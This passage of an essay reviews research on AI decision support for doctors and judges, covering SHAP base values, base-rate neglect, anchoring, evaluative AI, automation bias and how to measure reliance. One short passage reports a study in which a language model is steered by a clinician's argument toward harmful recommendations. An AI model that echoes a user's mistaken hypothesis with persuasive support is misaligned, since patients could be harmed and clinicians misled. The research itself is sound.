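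Designers can also let the weights vary from case to case. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (2019) describes a proposal to weight each input by its contribution to the current prediction. It calls the idea intuitive but notes that nobody had tested its usefulness. A similarity score doesn't solve the problem. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that people can't easily tell how much similarity a given score represents, and are unlikely to accept a case if they can't see why it counts as similar.

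Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, observed that an accurate image classifier may treat two pictures as neighbours when they look nothing alike to a person. They collected judgments about which of two images looked more like a third, then trained a model to match those judgments and classify correctly. In their experiments, people saw the nearest example from each class, without the model's prediction.

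Laypeople using this model's examples identified pneumonia on chest X-rays with 79.1% accuracy, 15.3% higher than with an ordinary classifier's examples. For telling butterflies from moths, the improvement was 34.8% over the ordinary classifier and 17.8% over a random baseline. The ordinary classifier's examples were therefore worse than the random baseline, even though that classifier was good at the task.

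This is good evidence that the similarity measure matters, at least for people with no training in reading X-rays. This doesn't mean designers should always choose the examples that look most alike. Examples that a separate model picks purely for their appearance don't show how the classifier made its prediction, and Liu and colleagues call this persuasion rather than justification. Also, a doctor who is already being misled by a resemblance hardly needs help noticing it, and may instead need a case that looks different but has the same abnormal blood test.

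Prototypes have another weakness as a remedy for base-rate neglect, because they could make a rare disease seem as likely as a common one. A screen with one typical case for each diagnosis gives a disease that affects one patient in a thousand as much space as one that affects one in three. The screen might still help a doctor who has forgotten the common disease.

One solution is to retrieve the most similar patients, regardless of what happened to them, and count the outcomes. Wallace and colleagues did something similar in work described in the 2020 survey. They used the percentage of nearest neighbours in the expected class to indicate how well the data supported a prediction. It is difficult to choose how many neighbours to count. If three of the 20 most similar patients went into shock, the rate is 15%, but with so few patients the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 38%. Counting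 2,000 patients would give a more precise rate, but those patients would be less like him.

### Why SHAP's base value is a poor substitute

Wang and colleagues proposed taking the base rate from SHAP. Every SHAP explanation adds its attributions to a base value, such as the 12% in the intensive-care example. The software already supplies this number, which Wang and colleagues treat as equivalent to the prior probability of the diagnosis.

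According to the SHAP documentation, the base value is the model's average output over a background sample. If the model overestimates most patients' risk, the base value could be 12% on a unit where only 6% of patients develop shock.

It may not be a percentage. For a yes-or-no prediction by XGBoost, the kind of model used in Wang and colleagues' dashboard, SHAP uses log-odds by default. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], so 12% becomes about −2. This confuses even people who use the software, let alone doctors. In *Output value in binary classification task is outside [0, 1] range*, a query on the project's website, asstergi (2018) asked how to interpret a base value that couldn't be a probability, and learned that it was in log-odds.

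Converting the number back to a probability doesn't fully solve the problem, because averaging log-odds and then converting the result doesn't give the average probability. If two patients have predicted risks of 50% and 1%, their average risk is 25.5%. Their log-odds are 0 and −4.6, which average −2.3, and that converts to only 9.1%. *Shap explanation of XGBoost Classifier*, a question on an XGBoost forum, describes a converted base value that also didn't match the proportion of positive cases in the training data.

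Attributions also depend on the background sample, even when the model and the case stay the same. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) illustrates this with a model that adds up its inputs. For the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, the output is 10. If the background is all zeros, the base value is 0 and the attributions are 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the background is instead drawn evenly from 0 to 10, each input averages about 5, so the base value is about 20 and the attributions are roughly −4, −3, −2 and −1.

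Designers may have good reasons to choose a background that does not reflect real prevalence. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) recommends choosing the background to suit the contrast the user wants, and *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) uses clusters of training cases, which could provide a baseline of similar patients. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that small random background samples make the attributions fluctuate.

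The conflict is clearest in *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2022), which predicted deaths from intensive-care data. Only 8.8% of the patients died, but the paper recommends a background in which half did. This background removed some odd-looking attributions and slightly improved the ranking of the inputs. A model using only the three top-ranked inputs scored 0.747 instead of 0.733 on a measure of how well it separated deaths from survivals (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But a doctor who read the resulting base value as the death rate could be badly misled. The researchers had also weighted deaths so heavily in training that they made up slightly more than half of the total weight, which tends to push predicted risks up.

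The base value therefore matches real prevalence only if the software averages probabilities, the background sample represents the people the system will be used on, and the predictions for those people are right on average. To check the last condition, a designer has to find out what proportion of those people had the outcome, and can then display that figure instead of the base value.

### Advice from a model that overpredicts dengue

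AI advice that reflects a distorted base rate can mislead people even if no number appears on the screen. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people in the United Kingdom to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue, based on ten symptoms that did not clearly identify any one illness. The instructions made clear that colds were the most common and that dengue was "very rare" in Europe.

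Participants gave their own answer for each patient, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. They did this for 60 patients with each of two models. One model was trained on equal numbers of cases of the three diseases, while about 90% of the other's training cases were dengue. The researchers selected patients so that each model was right exactly half the time. The models therefore made the same number of mistakes, but in different patterns.

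| Average across participants | Balanced model | Skewed model |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it was right | 55% | 12% |
| Kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 58% | 75% |

People resisted more of the bad advice with the skewed model than with the balanced one, but they also rejected most of the good advice. They gave up a right answer in 25% of the cases where the skewed model was wrong, compared with 42% for the balanced model. They corrected a wrong answer in only 12% of the cases where the skewed model was right, compared with 55% for the balanced model. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that some people noticed the skewed model's systematic errors and stopped relying on it altogether.

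The skewed advice still changed their diagnoses. Advice from the balanced model cut the odds of choosing dengue over a cold by about a fifth, while advice from the skewed model raised them by more than half. As the trials went on, people also chose dengue more often before seeing the advice when they worked with the skewed model, and less often when they worked with the balanced one. The researchers call this a compound bias, in which the model's skew amplifies people's own neglect of base rates.

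The effect on reliance is better supported because the researchers preregistered it. They added the analysis of changes over time later and class the findings on base rates as exploratory. At the start, people already chose dengue less often than a cold, so they weren't ignoring its rarity. They chose influenza about as often as a cold, which the researchers interpret as neglect of base rates, but the symptoms may have looked more like influenza. Choosing dengue more often as the trials went on wasn't necessarily irrational either, because the set of patients for the skewed model did contain a disproportionate number of dengue cases.

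Von Felten and colleagues recommend balanced training data, meaning equal numbers of cases of each disease. A model trained on such data could learn that a third of these patients have dengue, and it would still overpredict dengue in Europe unless somebody corrected its probabilities for the real rate. Everyone in the study read the same descriptions of how common the diseases were, so the study can't show whether that information helped.

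### Which base rate to show

For a system that raises flags, the most useful figure is the share of recent flags that proved right among people like those it is now assessing. The bail screen could show that 30 of 220 flagged defendants later committed a violent offence, compared with 50 of all 1,000 defendants. The judge could then see how much a flag should raise her estimate of the risk, without working through Bayes' rule in a ten-minute hearing.

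A probability from the system should already account for the base rate. A doctor who sees 78%, remembers that shock is rare and lowers her estimate to 40% has counted its rarity twice, unless she has reason to think the system's probabilities run too high. She needs to know what share of patients with predictions of about 78% went into shock. The rate of shock among all similar patients, whatever their predictions, is still worth showing beside the probability, with a plain description of who counts as similar and how many there were. A hospital-wide rate would do only if there were too few similar patients to calculate one.

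Even these figures are distorted, because no one can observe what detained defendants would have done if released or how treated patients would have fared without treatment. Released defendants are probably safer than detained ones, and an alarm that leads to successful treatment can be counted as false.

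## Anchoring and the search for confirming evidence

A doctor who knows the base rate can still misjudge a patient's risk because of the order in which she sees information. Anchoring is the tendency to keep later judgments too close to the first value one sees. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for support for a view one already holds and to give that support too much weight. Anchoring often leads to confirmation bias. If the doctor first reads "78% risk of shock", she starts her own estimate from that figure and then searches the chart for reasons to believe it.

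Even an irrelevant number can act as an anchor. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes 2006 research by Englich and colleagues in which experienced legal professionals threw two dice before choosing a sentence, and their sentences moved towards the total. A risk score, unlike a dice roll, contains information about the defendant, so a judge should usually move somewhat towards it, but it would be a mistake to move further than that information justifies.

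The doctor can anchor on the AI's output, on her own first opinion, or on the system's performance in the first few cases she sees.

### Both biases in one equation

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, describe the two biases as departures from Bayes' rule. For a choice between two diagnoses, the doctor's final odds are

odds = *F*^α × *A*^β × *P*^γ

Here *P* is the odds she gave the first diagnosis beforehand. *F* is how many times more likely her findings are under the first diagnosis than under the second, and *A* is the same ratio for the AI's output. An ideal reasoner sets all three exponents to 1. Someone who anchors on the AI has β above 1, and someone with confirmation bias has γ above 1.

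Suppose the doctor initially thinks an infection is twice as likely as internal bleeding (*P* = 2), but her findings are four times as likely with bleeding as with infection (*F* = ¼). The AI suggests infection, which it does 1.5 times as often for patients with an infection as for patients with bleeding (*A* = 1.5). The correct odds of infection are 2 × ¼ × 1.5 = 0.75, or a 43% chance. Her estimate rises to 53% if β is 2, or to 60% if γ is 2 instead, so either bias would lead her to treat the less likely condition.

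The equation describes how she weighs findings, but confirmation bias also affects which findings she has. If she never orders the test that would reveal bleeding, its result can't enter *F*. In their experiments, Rastogi and colleagues measured how often people agreed with the AI, which should increase with β, but they did not estimate the exponents.

### Ten seconds or twenty-five

The usual account of anchoring is that people start from the anchor and adjust away from it, but stop too soon because adjusting takes effort. If so, more time should reduce the bias. To test this, Rastogi and colleagues asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass a class, using ten facts about each student, such as past failures and absences. After 15 practice cases, participants judged 36 students with the AI's prediction on the screen. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student.

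The researchers told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, although it was right only 66.5% of the time on the test data. They also reversed the AI's correct prediction in eight of the 36 cases, using students of medium difficulty whom participants could plausibly judge correctly themselves. In those eight cases, participants disagreed with the AI 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. In the other cases, they disagreed about 10% of the time with either time limit.

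This fits the anchoring account, but everyone in the experiment saw the AI's predictions. The extra seconds may simply have given people time to read all ten facts, which would have helped them even without an anchor. The estimate is also imprecise. Each extra second added about one percentage point of disagreement, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8.

If time is scarce, it makes sense to spend it on the cases where the AI is most likely to be wrong. Rastogi and colleagues tried this with 479 new participants and an AI that used only seven of the ten facts, so that the participants had information the AI lacked.

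| Help and time per case | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was wrong and had low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, 17.5 seconds | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, 25 seconds if its confidence was low and 10 if high | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with "low" or "high" confidence on the screen | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Giving people more time when the AI was less confident had almost no effect by itself. People did significantly better on the AI's low-confidence mistakes when they could also see the confidence level, but still much worse than people without AI. No group saw the confidence level with a fixed time limit, so the extra time may have contributed nothing.

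People given more time only for the AI's doubtful predictions also agreed less often with its confident ones (84%, compared with about 88% in the groups given constant or random time). Rastogi and colleagues suspect that the long pauses made the AI seem worse than it was. This evidence suggests that doctors would benefit more from being shown which outputs are doubtful than from having more time to review all of them.

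### The user's own first answer

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested pathology experts who made one estimate alone and then another with AI advice. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's advice had a weight of 0.41 without time pressure and 0.48 with it, while the experts' own first estimates had weights of 0.57 and 0.50. Time pressure therefore seems to matter for experts too, though less than for the people judging students, and even under time pressure the experts' own estimates had slightly more influence than the AI's advice.

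If the AI is about as accurate as the expert and makes different mistakes, averaging their answers is a good policy, so a weight near a half isn't necessarily a bias.

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) notes, however, that people often discount advice far from their first judgment and more readily accept advice that fits what they already believe. It also notes that clinicians have sometimes moved towards an algorithm's estimate despite strongly disagreeing with it. According to *What's the Difference?* (2026), advice that agrees with people's first judgment also makes them more certain. That is reasonable if the two judgments are independent. But if the doctor and the system both relied on the same faulty oxygen reading, their agreement gives her no reason to be more confident.

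Anchoring complicates the choice of whether to show the AI's answer before or after users give their own. Cognitive forcing designs that ask for the user's answer first protect it from the AI's influence, and most of the clinicians who tried Wang and colleagues' dashboard wanted to form their own hypothesis first. But the user's first opinion can then become the anchor. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) summarises research in which people who decided first relied less on wrong advice, but radiologists who decided first also made less use of an AI that was more accurate than they were. In another comparison, people were 65% more likely to revise their answers if they had decided first, but the order made no significant difference to accuracy.

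### First impressions of a system

Nourani and colleagues (2021) studied how people's early experience with an AI system shapes their idea of it. Ma reports that participants who saw the system's strengths early made significantly more errors and were more prone to automation bias. Those who saw its weaknesses early made significantly fewer errors because they relied more on themselves, but they underestimated what the system could do.

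Two doctors can get opposite first impressions of the same system by chance. If the system is right 80% of the time and its mistakes are independent, about 33 of every 100 new users will see no mistakes in their first five cases, while about 26 will see at least two. A new user therefore needs a record of many cases, or an introduction that includes successes and failures in realistic proportions.

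### From findings to diagnosis, and back

The intensive-care doctor would think of both infection and bleeding if she reasoned forwards from the man's low blood pressure, low oxygen saturation, cold hands and recent bowel surgery. If she started with infection and reasoned backwards, she would notice that the low pressure and the surgery fit, and stop there. But cold hands, which she had dismissed as a problem for the finger probe, are more typical of heavy bleeding than of early septic shock.

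Kornowicz (2024) points out in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* that recommending an answer encourages users to reason backward from it, because the recommendation becomes their first hypothesis. Any explanation that follows then supports that hypothesis.

Starting from a diagnosis isn't always worse, though. In a 2003 study by Rudolph, described by Miller, trainee anaesthetists who fixated on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. This suggests that the doctor can safely begin with a hunch about infection, as long as something makes her look for signs that she is wrong.

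Wang and colleagues' framework and later work offer several ways to do that.

| What the doctor needs | Design | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A view of the patient before she has the AI's answer | Findings before the prediction | Tests of related designs, with mixed results |
| The case for other diagnoses | Attributions for several outcomes | Tests on laypeople, with mixed results |
| A reason to doubt her first answer | A premortem | Proposed by Wang and colleagues, who did not test its effect on errors |
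| To know how much depends on one doubtful fact | Sensitivity tests | Favourable test of a related design |

The premortem is the simplest and needs no AI. The doctor imagines that it is morning, the diagnosis of infection has proved wrong, and she has to say what she missed. This makes her look for other diagnoses, but she can only name conditions she thinks of herself.

A sensitivity test changes an input to see what happens to the output. In the earlier example, the system put the man's risk of shock at 78%, but at only 42% with his blood pressure alone. If the doctor removes the doubtful oxygen reading and sees the estimate fall by 36 points, she knows the probe is worth checking. She can also misuse the test by changing inputs until she gets the answer she wants.

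The closest evidence is on counterfactual explanations, which show people a change to the input instead of letting them choose one. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people judge eight loan applications with different kinds of help. Counterfactuals improved overall accuracy, although people found them less understandable. They also made people rely more on the AI when it was right, so it is unclear whether they made people better at noticing its mistakes.

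Attributions for several outcomes may be especially useful where no single symptom settles the diagnosis. Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025) studied such a diagnosis in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*. Eight physicians assessed explanations of ten real cases in which a patient had briefly lost consciousness from an epileptic seizure, a faint or a psychogenic seizure. Some explanations gave reasons for the predicted diagnosis, some showed what would have changed it, and others gave reasons for ruling out each alternative.

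Explanations that rule out alternatives at least mention them, and resemble how doctors narrow down a diagnosis. But the explanations in this study still supported only the AI's answer, since none gave a reason to think an alternative was right. The study also collected doctors' opinions of the explanations, but opinions can't show whether the explanations prevent errors.

### Evidence before advice

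Miller (2023) proposes that AI systems show evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one and then explaining it. He argues that a recommendation fixes the user's attention on one answer and takes away her control over which possibilities to examine. In hypothesis-driven decision support, which he calls "evaluative AI", the user picks the hypothesis and the system supplies the evidence.

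Miller illustrates the difference with two imaginary friends. Bluster tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence on both sides. At one of his talks, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. Their preference is weak evidence for the design, because people often like one kind of help but decide better with another.

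Miller's better argument comes from Klein's research on experts, who use intuition to narrow the possibilities to a few and then look for evidence about each. In Miller's example, a system examines a skin lesion that could belong to any of seven categories and highlights three. The doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The lesion's position on the back, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. She can then select melanoma and consider the evidence for and against it.

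Miller restricts the proposal to fairly serious decisions that people make rarely enough to have time to explore. That would include a doctor's diagnosis of one puzzling patient but might exclude a judge's rulings in a queue of ten-minute hearings. He also accepts that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that his design would probably take more effort.

To generate the evidence, Le and colleagues used a measure called weight of evidence:

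weight = ln[P(finding | diagnosis) / P(finding | any other diagnosis)]

Suppose 90% of patients who are bleeding have low blood pressure, compared with 60% of those who are not. A normal temperature occurs in 80% of bleeding patients and 40% of the others, and a clear surgical drain in 30% of bleeding patients and 90% of the others. The weights for bleeding are +0.41, +0.69 and −1.10, which sum to zero, so the findings leave the probability of bleeding at its base rate. But the doctor can see that the drain is the only evidence against bleeding, and can check whether it is blocked. Adding the weights assumes that the findings are independent once the diagnosis is known. Otherwise, the sum would count the same blood loss twice when two findings are signs of it.

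### Two experiments that disagree

Le and colleagues tested the design with 302 laypeople, who judged whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The AI was wrong about half of them. The Brier score in the table is the average squared gap between people's stated confidence and whether they were right. Lower scores are better, and someone who always stated 50% confidence would score 0.25.

| | AI's answer, with evidence for it | The same evidence, with the answer hidden | Evidence for all three prices, with the answer hidden |
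|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Total time | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

People with evidence for all three prices made significantly better judgments than either other group, and took no longer. The results in the middle column give a reason to be cautious about putting evidence before the prediction. Ninety-five other people explained their answers in writing, and those who saw evidence without its label often ignored it, apparently because they couldn't tell what it was evidence for.

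Showing people evidence for and against a price didn't protect them when that evidence was misleading. One house was expensive, but the evidence favoured a medium price and counted strongly against a high one, and every participant chose medium.

Kornowicz got a much less favourable result from 375 people in Germany. Each participant estimated the chance that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, based on 20 facts about them. In the group that followed Miller's design most closely, participants clicked buttons to see the evidence for and against.

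| Help | Brier score | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| AI's estimate only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| AI's estimate and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in Brier score were not significant, and four cases per person are too few for a precise comparison. People who could request evidence took significantly longer, by about a quarter, than those who saw only the AI's estimate. Only 63% of them opened the evidence in every round. When people in this group described their reasoning afterwards, they mentioned 1.6 facts on average, compared with 3.1 among people without AI. Kornowicz suspects that they had left part of the thinking to the AI.

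The designs differed in ways that could explain the conflict. Le and colleagues displayed the evidence on the screen, so participants didn't have to ask for it. Their task also had three possible answers. When there are only two, evidence against one is evidence for the other, which leaves little to explore. Neither experiment tested professionals. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working version for skin cancer, but Kornowicz listed it as untested in November 2024. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) uses Miller's idea to interpret the findings of a clinical case study, but doesn't test whether the design improves decisions.

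### Whose hypotheses, and whose accuracy

A system that waits for the doctor's hypotheses can't help with one she doesn't think of. If she considers only infection and dehydration, she may study the evidence for both and still miss the bleeding. Miller suggests that the system could offer a shortlist, or give no advice unless its assessment strongly conflicts with her choice. A shortlist restores some of the AI's influence but doesn't give her a single answer to fix on. Kornowicz cites a 2024 experiment by Cresswell and colleagues in which shortlists of likely answers made people more accurate at classifying images.

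The doctor's hypothesis may also distort the evidence if the system is a language model that responds to her arguments. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) compared a model's diagnosis before and after a clinician argued for a diagnosis, which was sometimes wrong. As the title indicates, the clinician's input could push the model in either direction. A doctor who wrongly suspects infection and asks such a system about it could get back a more persuasive argument for her mistaken diagnosis.

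Hiding the recommendation also has a drawback when the AI is more accurate than its user. In Le and colleagues' experiment, replacing the recommendation with evidence for every price reduced agreement with wrong answers by about 21 percentage points, but increased disagreement with right ones by about seven. If those rates held for an AI that was right in 900 of 1,000 cases, people would reject about 59 more right answers and avoid at most 21 mistakes. Showing the recommendation would be better for any AI that was right more than about 76% of the time.

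The rates would probably change with a more accurate AI, so 76% is only a rough guide, but it may help explain why the two experiments disagree. Le and colleagues' AI was right about half the houses, so people had a lot to gain from ignoring it. Kornowicz's was right for 15 of the 20 people in the sample, or 75%.

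## Trust that does not match the system's reliability

How much weight a doctor should give an alarm depends on how often the system is right, but she rarely knows that rate. Her impression of the system comes from a few memorable cases and her colleagues' opinions, and it may be far too favourable or far too harsh.

Lee and See's influential 2004 account of trust in automation defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable (quoted in Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023, *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*). Trust tends to increase reliance, which is what the person then does, but does not determine it. A judge may distrust a risk score and follow it anyway because she would have to write out her reasons for departing from it. A doctor who trusts an alarm system may still ignore a particular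 alarm because she can see that the finger probe has slipped off.

Calibrated trust matches the system's reliability. Suppose an alarm is right 70% of the time. A doctor who thinks it is right 95% of the time will probably follow it too often, and one who thinks it is right 40% of the time will probably ignore it too often. Lee and See call the first behaviour misuse and the second disuse.

Knowing the alarm's average accuracy may not help the doctor with a particular patient. If the alarm's mistakes are random, she can't tell them from its successes. Schemmer and colleagues point out that she should then follow every alarm if the system is more accurate than she is, and none if it is less accurate. No explanation of a single alarm could improve on that policy. But if the alarm is usually wrong about patients with cold hands, she can overrule it for those patients and follow it for the rest.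 She would then do better than she or the system would alone.

### Twelve wrong suggestions

Automation bias can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or to miss something the system failed to flag (an error of omission).

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested for errors of commission. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast-imaging findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram had a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

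| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The least experienced radiologists correctly rated two or three of the 12 mammograms that came with wrong suggestions, and the most experienced rated five or six correctly. Inexperienced radiologists were also significantly more likely than the others to follow a wrong suggestion that made the finding look more serious than it was.

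RSNA's news article about the experiment, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, reports that the very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience. It also shows that the interface could display the system's result as a heatmap, a common form of explanation. Its availability did not prevent these errors, although they might have been worse without it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, warns against applying these percentages to real screening. The AI was simulated, it was wrong far more often than the systems hospitals use, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings. Every mammogram also came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how often the radiologists would have rated the same 12 correctly without a suggestion.

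After the system's first ten suggestions were correct, the radiologists had good reason to think it was very accurate. A system that is right 95% of the time has a 60% chance of getting its first ten right, compared with about 3% for a system that is right 70% of the time, as this one was on the last 40 mammograms. Because the system got worse after the first ten, the experiment may show more about how slowly people notice a decline than about how they judge a system whose reliability is steady. This is still worth knowing, because real systems can decline without warning when the patients change.

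*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared how nine readers assessed the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. In some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. These results agree with Dratsch and colleagues' findings about novices but not about experts, though nine readers are too few to establish how much experience protects people from being misled by AI.

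Errors of omission can be just as serious. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The readers seem to have treated the absence of a prompt as evidence that the breast was healthy. Adding an explanation to each prompt can't correct this error, because the error occurs when there is no prompt.

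It is unclear how much of this is due to automation. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. People may rely on advice when they are unsure, whatever its source. Training doesn't fully protect them either. In one trial, researchers gave 44 physicians suggestions from a language model and inserted serious errors in half of the cases for one group. That group reasoned less accurately, although all the physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether the course reduced the effect of the errors.

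### After the system makes a mistake

In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described the opposite problem, which they called algorithm aversion. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that people discount an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it make a mistake, even when it still outperforms the human alternative.

Suppose a doctor working alone is wrong about 20% of patients and the system is wrong about 10%. If she sees the system make a mistake and goes back to deciding alone, she can expect 20 mistakes in her next 100 patients instead of 10. Her own mistakes don't lower her trust in the system, and she may never learn of them.

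How much one mistake should lower a clinician's trust depends on what she already knew about the system's record. If it was right about 900 of its last 1,000 patients, one more mistake lowers its record from 90% to 89.9%. If she has seen it assess only nine patients, all correctly, one mistake lowers the record from 100% to 90%, which gives her good reason to reconsider her trust. The kind of mistake matters too. The physician who noticed that AICare had flagged digestive disease when the data entry was zero learned something about how the system reads records, and could reasonably trust its summaries less.

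People don't always start out hostile to algorithms. Lee and colleagues cite 2019 research by Logg and others in which laypeople gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person. Perhaps people expect machines to be nearly perfect, so ordinary mistakes disappoint them. That would also fit the dengue study by von Felten and colleagues, in which people rejected most of the good advice from the model with the more conspicuous errors.

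Judges hear about their mistaken releases but not their mistaken detentions, so they may come to distrust only a risk assessment tool's low scores, even if its high scores are wrong just as often.

### Counting both kinds of mistake

Asking people how much they trust a system can't show whether they follow it at the right times. Schemmer and colleagues measure this by having people answer alone, see the AI's advice and then answer again. Raees and Papangelis found a step-by-step design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed.

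Schemmer and colleagues count only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right. If the two agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on herself. They then calculate two proportions:

relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's answer ÷ cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

relative self-reliance = first answers kept ÷ cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

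Someone who always switched to the AI's advice when she should and never when she shouldn't would score 1 on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Low relative AI reliance indicates underreliance, and low relative self-reliance indicates overreliance.

Suppose a hospital tests two explanations of the same alarms. In 20 cases, the doctor's initial judgment is wrong and the advice is right. In ten cases, the reverse is true.

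| | Plain explanation | More persuasive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice | 15 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Mistakes corrected | 15 | 18 |
| Right answers given up | 6 | 8 |
| Net gain in correct decisions | 9 | 10 |

Doctors given the persuasive explanation made one more correct decision but caught half as many of the system's mistakes. They became more accurate because they agreed with the system more, and the system was usually right when they disagreed with it. The persuasive explanation would therefore look better in a study that reported only accuracy.

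The net gain is

*A* × *m* − (1 − *S*) × *n*

where *A* is relative AI reliance, *S* is relative self-reliance, *m* is the number of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice, and *n* is the number with a right first answer and wrong advice. In the test, *m* was 20 and *n* was 10. If the system later deteriorates until those numbers are reversed, and the doctors behave as before, the plain explanation costs them 4.5 correct decisions (7.5 − 12) and the persuasive one costs them 7 (9 − 16). The hospital would have chosen the explanation that does more harm when the system fails.

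The choice also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The persuasive explanation corrects three more mistakes than the plain one and causes two more. If being talked out of a right answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a correction does good, the plain explanation is better even while the system works well. This could easily be true if, for example, the wrong advice is to send home a patient who is bleeding.

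*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found this trade-off when it compared several kinds of explanation. Explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance than attributions alone, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. The estimates are imprecise, and the loss of self-reliance could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.0% to 24.6%.

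*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a milder version. Written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the system presented its advice. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, not a significant difference. The explanations' effect on how often people followed the AI also didn't differ significantly between right and wrong advice, so the study found no sign that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

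Earlier results also conflict. Schemmer and colleagues list five experiments with attributions for individual predictions. The attributions improved appropriate reliance in two of them, worsened it in two and had no effect in the fifth.

The two proportions have limitations. Answering before seeing the AI's advice is a form of cognitive forcing, so people in these studies may well follow wrong advice less often than a doctor who reads the alarm before she sees the patient. The proportions also leave out every case where the person and the AI agree on a wrong answer, such as when the same faulty oxygen reading misleads both.

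### What the doctor needs to know

To trust the system the right amount, a doctor needs to know how reliable it is for the kind of patient she is treating. Suppose it is correct for 90% of a hospital's patients. It could be correct for 760 of 800 medical patients (95%) but only 140 of 200 who have just had surgery (70%). A doctor on the surgical ward who has been told only that the system is "90% accurate" will trust it too much, and a doctor on the medical ward who has been told the same will trust it slightly too little.

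She also needs the stated confidence to be calibrated, so that about 78 of every 100 patients given a figure of 78% go into shock. If far fewer do, a careful doctor who adjusts her trust to the number would do better without it.

The system's known limits matter most when it raises no alarm. A doctor who knows that the system was never tested on patients with pacemakers, or that it often misses slow internal bleeding, has a reason to examine those patients even without an alarm. Because this information is about the whole system, she needs it before the shift, or at least before the case.

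Finally, the doctor needs feedback on how often the alarms are right, and her own experience will not give her enough. If she follows up 50 alarms and finds that 30 were right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%. A hospital can get a much better estimate by pooling the results from all its doctors.

Sánchez reports that hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors using the model saw one alert at a time, so explaining each alert more clearly would probably not have revealed the problem.

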